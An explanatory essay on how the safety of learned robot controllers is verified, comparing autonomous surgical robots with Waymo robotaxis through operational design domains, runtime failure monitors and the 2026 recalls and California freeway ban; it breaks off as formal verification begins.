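# Verifying the safety of learned controllers in structured and open settings

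## Learned controllers and what makes a setting predictable

A learned controller is a program that controls a machine, such as a surgical robot or a driverless car, and gets its behaviour from training instead of from rules written by a programmer. Its core is a learned control policy, a trained function that turns sensor readings into commands many times a second. This function is now usually a neural network. Verifying a learned controller means showing, by proof, testing or both, that it meets a stated safety requirement under stated conditions.

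How hard it is to verify a learned controller depends heavily on its setting. Engineers call a setting structured when its objects, participants and events are few, known beforehand and largely under the operator's control. In an open setting, people, objects and events can enter without the operator's control, and nobody can list them all beforehand. By late 2026, driverless taxis carried the public in more than a dozen American cities, while surgeons still controlled operations on people. This is surprising because surgery is the usual example of a structured setting and the public road of an open one, so it seems that a surgical robot should be easier to verify than a car. Part of the explanation is that "structured" covers several properties, and an operating room has only some of them.

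### The control loop

A control policy works in a loop. Sensors measure the machine and its surroundings, the policy computes a command from the measurements, and actuators (motors, brakes, a cutting current) carry out the command. The sensors then take new measurements, which reflect both the machine's movement and other changes around it. Engineers call the loop closed because each output helps determine the next input. A program that labels photographs has no such loop, because a wrong label doesn't change the next photograph.

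In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) built a loop of this kind to remove a rabbit's appendix with two robot arms. The policy takes in an endoscope image of 320 by 192 pixels and, for each arm, the roll of the instrument's shaft, its tilt and its depth in the body. It then computes a plan of 16 small steps. Each step specifies how far each tip should move and turn, how wide each jaw should open, and whether to switch on the cutting current. The arms carry out three of the steps, then the software discards the rest and computes a new plan from fresh readings. Computing a plan took a median of 23.5 milliseconds, but the arm responds to a command only after 85 milliseconds and then approaches its target gradually. The software therefore skips the opening steps of each plan, which would already be out of date. The policy's inputs also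 reach back only 0.2 seconds, which is too short to show how far the operation has progressed, so a surgeon supplied that information by pressing a key at each new phase.

Policies like this one come from imitation learning. People record an expert at work and adjust the network until its commands match what the expert did next in each recorded situation. Yee and colleagues used 849 recordings of surgery performed with hand-held instruments on four live rabbits. In reinforcement learning, the policy tries actions, usually in a simulator, without being shown the correct ones. A numerical reward scores the outcome, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. CU Medicine's *CUHK’s newly created embodied intelligence platform* describes a system from Hong Kong that drew back tissue, picked up gauze and clipped a blood vessel in a live animal. Yee and colleagues classify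 its policies as trained by reinforcement learning in simulation.

For safety, the important difference between reinforcement learning and imitation learning is what their training leaves out. In reinforcement learning, a policy makes thousands of mistakes and also trains on recovering from them, but only from mistakes that the simulator can represent. Imitation learning starts from recordings of a competent person, who makes few mistakes to recover from. An expert surgeon, for example, seldom lets an instrument drift two centimetres off course, so the recordings contain few examples of how to bring it back.

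A small error can lead to many more. For example, a policy might issue ten commands a second for 30 seconds, 300 in all, and err on one command in a thousand as long as the situation resembles its training data. If every error stays isolated, the expected number of bad commands in a run is 0.3. If instead the first error moves the machine into a state absent from the training data and every later command is also bad, the expected number rises to about 41, with about a 26% chance of any error occurring in the run. In this second case, with an error rate ε and T commands, the expected number is roughly εT²/2 as long as εT is small, so it grows with the square of the run's length. Real systems fall between these two extremes, since many small deviations die out by themselves.

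Low error on recorded data is therefore weak evidence of safety. Yee and colleagues compared versions of their policy in a simulator that ended a run when an instrument's shaft strayed more than 10 millimetres from its entry port in the abdomen. As they let training adjust more of the image-processing network, the average error on recorded demonstrations fell from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of simulated runs that ended in a violation rose from 6% to 69%. These percentages are coarse because each version had only 16 runs (1 violation against 11), but the gap is too wide to be due to chance. The result is consistent with the explanation that errors build on one another, but doesn't prove it, because a network with more adjustable parts may simply have fitted quirks of the recordings.

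Two smaller findings from the same work show that feedback can have unexpected effects. A policy that receives the opening of the jaws as an input learns to keep closing a jaw whenever it is already closed, so the team left that input out. Computing a new plan after every step, instead of after every three, raised violations from 19% to 69%.

### The form of a safety claim

Since the loop runs through the world, a statement about a policy's safety has to include the world. Its general form is conditional: if the environment stays within a set E, the probability of harm per hour, per mile or per operation is at most p. E holds everything that the people making the claim took for granted, from the weather and the type of road to the patient's anatomy, the lighting and the model of the camera. (For a commercial product, the written version of E is the operational design domain, or ODD.)

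A passenger or a patient cares about harm as such, whether or not the environment was in E at the time. Let q be the share of miles on which it lies outside E, and h the probability of harm per mile out there. Then

P(harm) ≤ (1 − q) × p + q × h

In an invented example, p is one in ten million, q is one in a hundred thousand and h is one in ten. Then q × h is one in a million, ten times p. Even if further testing inside E reduced p to zero, the total would fall by less than a tenth.

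So the claim can fail because the world leaves the set E or because the number p is wrong inside it. In practice the two can be hard to tell apart. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, from running driverless cars on the state's freeways. Three of its cars had driven into a construction zone on 5 November, and a day later another tried to get round highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic, according to *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026), a report in the Bulgarian newspaper СЕГА. The department cited repeated entries into zones with workers and machinery, and its spokesman mentioned similar incidents in May. Waymo suspended freeway rides in all its markets.

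If the company's E for freeways left out active construction zones, the cars went outside E and no figure for p applied there. If E included such zones, any risk estimate the service relied on was too low. An outsider can't tell which is true without seeing E, so it is fair to want E in writing.

Failure through p often starts with trials drawn from the easy end of E. *In vitro development of the Autonomous Colonoscope Robot System (ACRS)* (2026) describes a robot that moved a colonoscope through a simplified model of the colon with a high success rate and no human help. Its developers caution that the model lacked a real colon's extra bends, the loops the instrument can form in it, soiling, and the resistance of living tissue. If E is defined as human colons, the success rate from this model does not support p. With E limited to the model, p may well be right, but knowing that does not benefit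 patients.

Narrowing E makes p easier to establish but raises q, because the world falls outside E more often. For verification, a setting counts as "structured" if one can choose a narrow E and the world still stays inside it.

### Seven properties behind the word "structured"

Who can enter a setting and how many independent agents act in it determine how long the description of E must be. Evidence about p builds up faster when the task is more repeatable, because each trial is then a better guide to the next. A person or machine can notice that conditions have left E only if the sensors can detect the change, and the speed of change determines how much time remains to respond. Whether stopping is safe and whether an expert is supervising mostly affect h, the harm outside E.

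The table below rates three settings on these properties. "Good" means good for verification. The ratings are rough judgements, and several are open to argument. The factory cell is an industrial robot behind a fence, and opening the fence's gate cuts the power.

| Property | Fenced factory cell | Operating room | City street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can enter | Good: nobody while the robot runs | Good: named staff and one patient | Poor: anyone, at any time |
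| Independent agents | Good: none | Mixed: a small trained team, plus a body that breathes and bleeds | Poor: dozens of strangers with plans of their own |
| Repeatability of the task | Good: the same part in the same place | Mixed: the same steps on different anatomy | Mixed: the same roads, never the same traffic |
| What sensors can pick up | Good: the position of every part | Mixed to poor: visible surfaces, with vessels underneath and blood on the lens | Mixed: a wide view all round, with blind spots behind parked vans |
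| Speed of change | Good: the robot sets the pace | Mixed: slow for minutes, then a bleed within seconds | Poor: fractions of a second |
| Safety of stopping | Good: at worst a spoiled part | Poor in the middle of a step: the patient is open and may be bleeding | Mixed: usually safe at the kerb, less so in a junction or a fast lane |
| Expert supervision | Mixed: a technician within call | Good: a surgeon at the table | Poor: nobody at the wheel of a driverless taxi |

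On these ratings, the usual contrast between the operating room and the street is about half right. The operating room rates better than the street on access, agents, speed and supervision, no better on repeatability, and worse on sensing and stopping. It also rates well below the factory cell, which is what people tend to picture when they call a setting structured.

The patient's body makes surgery hard to predict. Hospital staff control who enters the operating room and which tools are available, but each patient's anatomy and disease are unique, as *Next‐Generation Surgery* points out, and a surgeon often has to judge during the operation where diseased tissue ends and healthy tissue begins. Tissue also deforms under the instrument, so a map made before the first cut becomes outdated as the surgeon works. According to *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*, breathing, sideways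 shifts of the organs between the lungs, and the nearness of the great vessels will probably delay autonomous surgery in the chest.

Controlling who enters the room doesn't protect E from smaller changes, either. Yee and colleagues had trained a separate program to recognise the phase of the operation from video. The endoscope they used on the live rabbits produced different pictures, and the program's output agreed with the surgeon on only 24.6% of control steps, so the surgeon had to press keys to indicate the phase.

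Whether it is safe to stop the robot depends largely on when it stops. In one of the four rabbits, a joint-limit guard halted the robot before the policy had sent any command that reached tissue, and the surgeon finished by hand. If the robot had halted with a vessel half divided, the animal would have been left bleeding with an instrument in the way. The halt was harmless because it came early and because someone qualified was at the table. The second reason is a problem for the whole supervision row, because supervision depends more on how people use a room than on the room itself. As the machine takes over more of the work, it relies less on supervision, and the operating room's advantage in that row shrinks. Strictly speaking, evidence from supervised operations is about the policy and the surgeon together.

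Surgery is also too broad a category, because some procedures are more predictable than others. Bone hardly deforms, so a scan from the day before still describes it. *AI-driven perioperative risk stratification and complication management in craniomaxillofacial surgery* summarises a reported case in which a robot placed dental implants to a plan based on a scan, while an infrared camera tracked small movements of the patient's head. Blood vessels provide a different kind of structure. In *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) compare arteries and veins to a highway, because imaging shows the route, the vessel walls confine the instrument, and the operator only twists, pushes or pulls a wire. A loop of bowel has none of these advantages. In driving, a freeway has fewer kinds of road user than a city street but is a much worse place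 to stop.

### Levels of autonomy, and where the two fields stand

Both fields use similar-looking scales to grade machines by how much a human still does. The common scale for cars comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body. At level 0 a person drives, though the car may give warnings or brake briefly in an emergency. A level 1 system helps with either steering or speed, and a level 2 system helps with both, while the driver keeps watching the road. At level 3 the system drives under limited conditions, and the driver must take over on request. A level 4 system also drives only under limited conditions, but it needs nobody to take over because it can bring the car to a low-risk stop itself. A level 5 system can do the same without those limits.

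*Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) sorts surgical robots into five levels of autonomy. A level 1 robot moves only under the surgeon's continuous control, like the da Vinci, which the surgeon steers from a console. A level 2 robot carries out preprogrammed actions for one specific task. A level 3 robot plans a strategy for the individual patient and carries it out once the surgeon approves. A level 4 robot performs whole procedures with minimal human intervention, and a level 5 robot is fully autonomous. Lee and colleagues found 49 surgical robots among the devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and 2023: 42 at level 1, four at level 2, three at level 3 and none higher. The three at level 3 mill bone for joint surgery, position needles for prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles.

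Experts disagree on how to apply the scale. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, put robotic bone milling and the lasers that reshape the cornea at level 4, whereas Lee and colleagues put bone milling at level 3. Gumbs and colleagues would even count the pacemaker as effectively level 5, since it senses, decides and acts for years with no clinician in the loop. Level numbers are even harder to compare between cars and surgery, because a level 4 car can drive with nobody aboard, while at level 4 as Gumbs and colleagues use it, a surgeon has set the parameters and is watching. They also note that the autonomy in their surgical examples is programmed, not learned. The machine executes a fixed sequence that a clinician has checked, so these devices provide little evidence about how to verify a learned policy.

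On the roads, level 4 is an ordinary commercial service. Waymo had covered 271.3 million rider-only miles (miles with no human driver in the car) by the end of June 2026 and was adding about 50 million a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Waymo's own comparison gives 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) counted 14 cities in September, and UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, citing TechCrunch, reported 15 markets by December. In California alone, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 51,000 a day, according to state regulator data reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). The freeway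 ban in November did not stop service on city streets.

Surgeons still control operations in hospitals, according to Nordqvist's *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (September 2026). *From the operating room to the cloud*, a review from October 2026, describes the evidence for artificial intelligence that performs surgical subtasks by itself as mostly preclinical. No trial published by late 2026 appears to have let a learned policy cut, stitch or cauterise human tissue on its own, although a small trial could have escaped notice. Surgeons also kept control in recent firsts in human patients. In an FDA-approved study, a surgeon in Florida controlled the instruments himself when he removed a prostate from 35 miles away (WSVN, *66-year-old man undergoes groundbreaking remote robotic surgery near Orlando*, 2026). A surgeon was also at the controls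 in the first human trial of robot-assisted cataract surgery (UCLA Samueli Newsroom, *UCLA Research Leads to World’s First Robotic-Assisted Cataract Surgery*, 2025).

The cataract robot is a borderline case, though. According to ESCRS's *A New Era in Cataract Surgery*, its artificial intelligence identifies the tissues of the eye and guides the arm's movements, and its makers are aiming for more automation. The hair-transplant robot at level 3 is also borderline. Its maker advertises machine learning that recognises and tracks follicles, a feature that Lee and colleagues did not find in the FDA summary. By that description, the learned part picks out the target but does not move the tool.

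Learned policies have operated on living tissue in animals. Yee and colleagues' policy completed three of four rabbit appendectomies under supervision. The Chinese company Shanghai MedBot reported that its robot got 88% of the steps of a pig's gallbladder removal right at the first attempt. Mewburn Ellis' *No Hands on Deck* adds that the system is not approved for use on people.

Surgery allows more control over the surroundings than driving does, but that control is not enough to verify that a learned controller is safe. A car has the advantage that it can usually stop, and a robotaxi fleet operates in its setting so often that people can count the harm. In the three completed rabbit operations, by contrast, the learned policy was in control for a total of 65.7 seconds.

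## Limiting the operating conditions and detecting when they are left

Testing a claim of the form "safe as long as the environment stays within E" requires a written description of E. In driving, this description is called the operational design domain (ODD). SAE International defines it to cover weather, geography, time of day, and the kinds of road and traffic that must be present or absent. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) note in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* that, in aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency applies the concept to any AI-based system.

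To use an ODD, engineers list the conditions that affect safety, set a limit for each, and test the system inside those limits. Once the system is in service, something has to detect when conditions leave the ODD, and the system then has to respond, for example by stopping or handing over to a person. Detection and response happen in traffic or inside a patient, where there is less time to correct mistakes than at a desk or on a test track.

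### From a list of conditions to limits

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, worked out part of an ODD for a car that parks itself after the driver gets out. They first listed what the car must be able to do, such as detect obstacles, and the outside conditions each ability depends on. For obstacle detection, these include the weather, the angle of the sun, the lighting and the layout of the car park. Then they took one hazard, a collision with a pedestrian hidden by an object, and traced it back through its possible causes to conditions that can be measured. For example, braking depends on whether the surface is wet, so they included the state of the surface in the list.

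Each condition is then defined numerically. Rain is light below 0.25 centimetres an hour and heavy from 0.77. Fog has five grades, the worst with visibility under 60 metres. The grades follow a guide from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, and the full description matches OpenODD, a machine-readable format from the standards body ASAM. A program can then check at any moment whether rain, fog and speed are within their limits, provided the car can measure them.

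Setting a separate limit for each condition isn't enough, because conditions interact. A speed that is safe in clear air may be too fast in fog. Engineers therefore divide an ODD into a taxonomy, which lists the parameters and their ranges, and an ontology, which describes how the parameters depend on one another. The ontology is harder to write by hand. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance used a decision tree, a simple learning method that produces if-then rules, to refine the limits from simulated drives. Someone should check the resulting rules, because two of those they published conflict. In the same light, fog and sun, one rule excludes every speed above 43.79 km/h, while another allows speeds above 56.64 km/h if rain is no heavier than 1.84 centimetres an hour. A car driving at 60 km/h in dry weather would therefore be outside the ODD under the first rule and inside it under the second.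 The most likely explanation is an error in converting the tree to a list, but a monitor that used the list would contain the same error.

Christensen and colleagues derive the whole ODD from recordings. Every recorded condition that belongs in the ODD becomes an anchor point, with as many coordinates as there are parameters. Around each anchor xᵢ sits a smooth bump αᵢ, equal to 1 at the anchor and falling towards 0 with distance. The bumps combine into a single score for any new condition x:

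α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

If two anchors contribute 0.5 and 0.4 and the rest contribute nothing, the score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. A condition counts as inside when its score reaches a threshold. The method sets this threshold using held-out recordings, so that it wrongly excludes at most a chosen share of them. Conditions known to lie outside must score below a second, lower value. If one doesn't, the method shrinks the bump that contributes most to its score, and repeats this until all of them score below that value.

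An example with two parameters shows the advantage. Suppose a company has driven at 100 km/h only in dry weather and has driven in heavy rain only at 40 km/h. Separate ranges for speed and rain would allow 100 km/h in heavy rain. The smallest convex shape around the recordings would still allow 70 km/h in moderate rain, which the company has never tried. The bumps exclude both combinations unless a recording lies close by.

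However, the method can only use recorded parameters. If the recordings include speed, rain and light but not traffic cones, the derived ODD has no limit on cones, and a lane full of them scores the same as an empty one. Someone also has to decide which recordings belong inside the ODD, because a car having driven in certain conditions is weak evidence that it was safe there.

### Too many combinations to test

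Twenty yes-or-no conditions, such as whether it is raining or whether a cyclist is present, produce 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. At ten minutes each, testing every combination once would take about 20 years of continuous driving. With three values per condition, the number of combinations rises to about 3.5 billion. One successful test per combination would also reveal little about a failure that occurs once in a thousand tries.

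Testers can therefore compromise by covering every pair of values rather than every combination. Twenty yes-or-no conditions have 760 such pairs, but each test covers 190 of them, and eight well-chosen tests can cover them all. These tests would include any two conditions that cause a failure together, but could easily miss a failure that requires three, such as rain, low sun and a cyclist.

Another approach is the situation coverage grid, a table with one row for every combination of a few chosen factors. Proma, Vázquez and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle*, built one for a robot vehicle that patrols a warehouse. Its four factors are whether the vehicle is passing through a door, whether a fixed obstacle is in its path, whether a person is present, and whether another vehicle is present, which makes 16 situations. Tests give the probability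 of failure in each situation and the probability of moving from it to each of the others. From an empty aisle, for example, there is a 3% chance per step that a person appears and a 1% chance of failure.

Together the rows form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. A program can use it to calculate the vehicle's risk of failing within nine steps, which is 20% from an empty aisle and 44% if another vehicle is nearby. These numbers only illustrate the method, and one wouldn't want to rely on them, because the lowest risk, 11%, is for a vehicle with an obstacle, a person and another vehicle around it.

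The grid stays manageable because it has few factors and because Proma and colleagues drop any row that never came up in testing. In their example, they assume that tests never produced the four situations in which the vehicle meets an obstacle while passing through a door, which leaves 12 rows. Yet their hazard analysis had identified doorways as places where the vehicle must slow down. They acknowledge that this method can drop rare but dangerous situations. Keeping the untested rows and treating them as outside the ODD would be more cautious. The vehicle would then have to stop at a blocked doorway, which its sensors can detect.

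A grid also can't contain a factor that nobody thought of. For example, few people listing conditions for a freeway would include a traffic break, in which California Highway Patrol cars weave slowly across the lanes to hold traffic back.

### Monitors and their thresholds

Because the list is never complete, engineers add a runtime monitor, a separate program that checks the policy as it runs and reports when its inputs, outputs or conditions look wrong. The simplest kind compares measurements with the written limits. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance feed the measurements into a Bayesian network, a probabilistic model of how variables depend on one another, to continuously estimate how likely a car's object detector is to be right.

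Other monitors need no list of conditions. Some estimate whether the current input resembles the training data. In one method, a neural network reduces each camera image to a set of numbers, and the monitor measures how far these are from the numbers for the training images. A large distance suggests distribution shift, a difference between the data a policy was trained on and the data it now receives. Another method trains several policies on the same data and measures how much their commands differ, on the assumption that they will agree where training data were plentiful and disagree elsewhere.

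Each monitor needs a threshold, the score at which it raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more failures but causes more false alarms. One way to set it is conformal calibration, in which engineers record the highest score in each of, for example, 19 successful runs and use the largest as the threshold. Another successful run under the same conditions is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, so the chance that it ranks highest and triggers a false alarm is at most one in 20. This guarantee doesn't limit the number of missed failures, and it no longer holds when conditions change, for instance at another hospital with different cameras.

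A learned monitor also has its own operating domain. Christensen and colleagues exclude neural detectors from their method because each would need training, assurance and another ODD. The phase-recognition program in the rabbit operations failed outside its domain when a new endoscope produced pictures unlike those it had learned from, although it wasn't a safety monitor.

### A failure detector for surgical policies

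*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor that scores events instead of single images. A network learns from successful demonstrations to predict the scene four steps ahead, using the last few images and the commands sent to the robot in between. The monitor then measures how poorly the real image fits the prediction. Training uses no examples of failure, which is useful because recordings of surgical failures are scarce.

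They used imitation policies for four tasks. Two tasks, picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post, were simulated. The other two, pulling back tissue and inserting a small tube called a shunt, ran on a research version of the da Vinci robot with synthetic tissue. The team defined 20 kinds of failure and collected 320 failed runs, 20 for each kind in simulation and 10 for each kind on the real robot, plus 80 successful runs. They induced 230 of the failures by forcing the gripper open, making the needle slip, holding the tissue fast, placing a stray needle in the scene, overlaying drops of blood on the image, or freezing the camera. In the other 90, the policy failed without interference.

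The table shows how their monitor compared with other kinds on the same runs.

| What the monitor scores | Camera | Failures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit between commands and what follows (Huang and colleagues) | On the robot's wrist | 95.6% | 2.5% |
| The same | Fixed, with a wider view | 46.2% | 0% |
| Familiarity of the current image and arm position | On the robot's wrist | 61.9% | 2.5% |
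| Disagreement among three policies | Both | 32.2% | 2.5% |
| Verdict of a general vision-language model | On the robot's wrist | 17.8% | 16.2% |

Much of the difference between the first and third rows comes from movements that go wrong while each single image can still look ordinary. When the ring was made to slip, the familiarity monitor caught two of 20 failures from the wrist camera, while Huang and colleagues' new monitor caught all 20. The frozen camera accounts for less of the gap. The familiarity monitor caught only one of 10 such failures because a frozen image still looks familiar. The new monitor caught nine because a still scene doesn't fit commands to move the arm, though Huang and colleagues add that a simple dedicated check might be enough for this fault. Disagreement among policies flagged none of the 20 failures in which blood covered the view during needle pickup, so three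 policies can evidently be wrong together without diverging. The vision-language model raised the alarm about as often in successful runs as in failed ones, which makes its alarms nearly useless.

The camera's position mattered more than the threshold. Even when Huang and colleagues reset the thresholds afterwards to allow 5% false alarms, they detected only 48.8% of failures with the fixed camera. The missed signs, such as a needle sitting loosely in the jaws, were probably too small to see from there. This matters for surgery through small incisions, where the camera is usually an endoscope inserted through its own port and the instruments carry no cameras. Neither test camera matches the endoscope's view exactly.

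The 95.6% figure also looks less reliable when induced and spontaneous failures are counted separately. From the wrist camera, the monitor caught 98.7% of induced failures but 87.8% of spontaneous ones. From the fixed camera, the figures were 56.5% and 20%. Spontaneous failures are closer to what a hospital would encounter, and induced failures tend to be more obvious. A ring that ends up slightly out of line with its post is harder to detect, and the wrist-camera monitor missed seven of 20 such failures.

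The 2.5% false alarm rate comes from two runs in 80, so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from under 1% to almost 9%. The rate averaged 4.7% over four separately trained versions of the monitor. Even 2.5% may be too high. Four out of five runs in the test were failures, but if a working policy failed once in 1,000 runs, those runs would produce about one correct alarm and 25 false ones, and a surgeon might reasonably start to ignore the alarms. If the tasks were independent, an operation made up of 50 tasks of this length would have about a 72% chance of at least one false alarm.

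On average, alarms came 0.98 seconds after a failure began. At the real robot's rate of about ten commands a second, that delay allows roughly ten bad commands. When an object started in an unfamiliar position, the delay was 3.4 seconds. Huang and colleagues also leave the fifth step open, since their system raises an alarm but has no way to recover. All the demonstrations came from one operator, and nobody has yet tried the monitor on real tissue.

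### Waymo's moving limits

Waymo's public service in 2026 tested the same steps. In California, the company's ODD is tied to its permits. On 14 August the California Public Utilities Commission (2026) approved a passenger safety plan that Waymo had submitted more than six months earlier, on 28 January, to cover a larger operating area and a new vehicle. Waymo also narrowed its operating limits repeatedly that year, which can take less than a day.

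Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes the first case. On 20 April an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It correctly detected water that might be too deep to cross, but it responded wrongly, slowing down and then driving on. The same day, Waymo excluded times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads, using weather-based controls and changes to the cars' maps. The recall, filed on 6 May, covered 3,791 vehicles. NHTSA recorded these restrictions as an interim remedy and required an amended report once a full remedy existed.

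CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that even with the new limit, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. The April restrictions applied to faster roads, so the cars may have met water on streets that were still permitted, or the weather controls may have missed it.

On freeways, detection was part of the problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one event on 11 April and five on 19 April in which Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. According to the filing, the software may have failed to recognise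 the zone or given priority to avoiding another hazard. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and in June decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned works. It started returning to freeways on 25 June, and by 29 June all its driverless cars had the update.

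The next recorded entries came about three months after that remedy. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, citing the recall filing, reports that between 1 October and 6 November eight cars failed to recognise freeway lanes closed by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles. If the press date of 5 November is right, these eight include the three cars near Burlingame that the state later cited. On 6 November Waymo narrowed its operating scope to keep cars away from such closures. On 9 November three more cars drove into a construction zone marked with cones, and Waymo tightened its restrictions again on 10 and 11 November.

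On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways by adding a restriction to its deployment permit, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The department noted that the latest entries came despite earlier restrictions and fixes, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). The ban will last until Waymo provides enough evidence that its cars can drive safely on freeways, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

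On 19 November, Waymo filed a recall of all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over the closed lanes (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo still had no final remedy around the start of December, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, and the ban appeared to be in force on 3 December. Federal investigators were meanwhile examining whether an earlier software fix had stopped the cars from passing school buses.

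In each case Waymo replaced a condition that the car had to recognise on the spot with one that the company could look up beforehand. It limited driving by weather and location instead of the presence of deep water, and by a list of planned works instead of the presence of a coned-off lane. Finally, it excluded freeways altogether. This last limit is much easier to enforce, because the car's map shows whether a road is a freeway, regardless of any roadworks. If the limit of 6 November relied on advance knowledge of closures, it would have missed any that a crew set up late or moved.

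The second recall of 19 November shows another way a car can lose track of a condition. On 8 May a Waymo car stopped at an intersection on a police officer's signal. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors, and when the way looked clear the car drove off without permission and collided with another vehicle. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November. The car had sensed the condition correctly but failed to retain it, and a monitor that uses only the current image would have the same weakness.

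Entries into closed lanes were rare relative to the distance driven. There were 11 in 40 days, during which the fleet would have covered roughly 22 million miles on freeways and streets together, based on its rate of about 50 million miles a quarter. None of the 11 caused a collision or an injury, but that result is compatible with a collision risk as high as 24% per entry, and the people at risk were road workers on foot. The count may also be too low, because an entry the car doesn't detect is recorded only if someone notices it later or from outside.

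### What a surgical team can fix beforehand

A surgical team can choose limits that it can check in advance, as Waymo did when it withdrew from freeways. The team usually gives up less by doing so, because a surgeon can operate in the ordinary way on a patient who falls outside the operational design domain (ODD). The table gives a rough ODD for an operation through small incisions.

| Condition | When the team learns of it | Can the team hold it fixed? |
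|---|---|---|
| The patient's build, earlier operations, stage of disease | At selection | Yes, by leaving some patients out |
| Where the instruments enter the body | During set-up | Mostly, within what the anatomy allows |
| Model of endoscope, brightness and colour of its light | During set-up | Yes at the start, until blood or smoke changes the picture |
| Scar tissue that binds organs together | Often only once the camera is inside | No, but the team can decide not to start the policy |
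| The course of a vessel beneath the surface | Partly from a scan, sometimes only on reaching it | No |
| Bleeding | When it starts | No |

Someone checks the conditions in the upper rows once, before the policy takes control, and they mostly stay the same, like a restriction to certain roads. The conditions in the lower rows appear while the machine is working, as a lane closure might.

The failures that Huang and colleagues studied divide in much the same way. A team could prevent a bad starting position or a stray needle by checking the scene first. This would be better than waiting for the monitor, which took over three seconds to react to an unfamiliar starting position. Preparation cannot rule out a needle that slips, tissue that does not move, or blood on the lens.

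Selection also narrows the evidence. If a trial admits only slim patients without earlier operations, its results hold only for similar patients, and a hospital that later relaxes the criteria has no test results for the patients it adds. Relaxing them is tempting because the excluded patients are often the harder cases, where help would be most welcome.

### The value of a limit that nobody can sense

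The bound on harm from the first section, (1 − q) × p + q × h, can take detection into account. As before, p and h are the probabilities of harm per mile inside and outside the ODD, and q is the share of miles outside. Now let d be the share of miles outside on which the system has detected the exit, and r the probability of harm per mile once it has detected it and responded. Then

P(harm) ≤ (1 − q) × p + q × [(1 − d) × h + d × r]

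In the invented example there, q × h was one in a million, ten times the risk from inside. The two detection rates from the surgical study serve here purely as examples. If the response is perfect, so that r is zero, a d of 95.6% reduces the outside risk to about 0.04 in a million, less than half the risk from inside. A d of 46.2% leaves it at 0.54 in a million, still most of the total. In Waymo's flooding case, the car detected the water but slowed down without stopping, which left r close to h, so detection reduced the risk little. For the cars that failed to recognise closed lanes, d was zero.

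A limit can therefore reduce harm by keeping the system out of bad conditions, which lowers q and requires information in advance, or by triggering a good response once the system is in them, which requires a sensor. If the system can't sense the crossing and nobody can check for it beforehand, the limit doesn't reduce the risk to a road worker or a patient. A regulator can still use the limit to see which conditions the tests covered, and it can help establish afterwards whether a car was somewhere it shouldn't have been.

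Broad limits that are easy to check may rule out too much useful driving. Waymo stopped all its freeway trips in the country because of 11 entries into closed lanes, and many of its passengers presumably made the same journeys on city streets, which have risks of their own. Whether that made anyone safer overall depends on crash rates by type of road, which the fleet totals don't show. The case for a narrower limit is strong when it can be enforced almost exactly and the broad one would rule out a lot of useful driving. It is weaker here, because Waymo had tried narrower limits in April, in June and on 6 November, and cars drove into closed lanes after each of them.

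An ODD could therefore list, next to each limit, the instrument or person that would detect a crossing and how soon. A sensor might detect rain within seconds, and the surgeon would identify scar tissue before the policy starts. For a vessel hidden under fat, the entry may have to be that nobody would notice it until it bled.

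## Proving safety from a model of the setting

Within the limits of an ODD, engineers can support a safety claim with proof as well as testing. If they can describe the machine's motion with equations and bound everything that might disturb it, they can sometimes prove that the machine never reaches a dangerous state. The probability of that particular harm is then zero as long as the equations and bounds hold, but they may not hold on a given road or in a given patient.

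### What a proof needs

Engineers call this approach formal verification. For a control loop, it starts from a model of the dynamics:

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ, wₜ)

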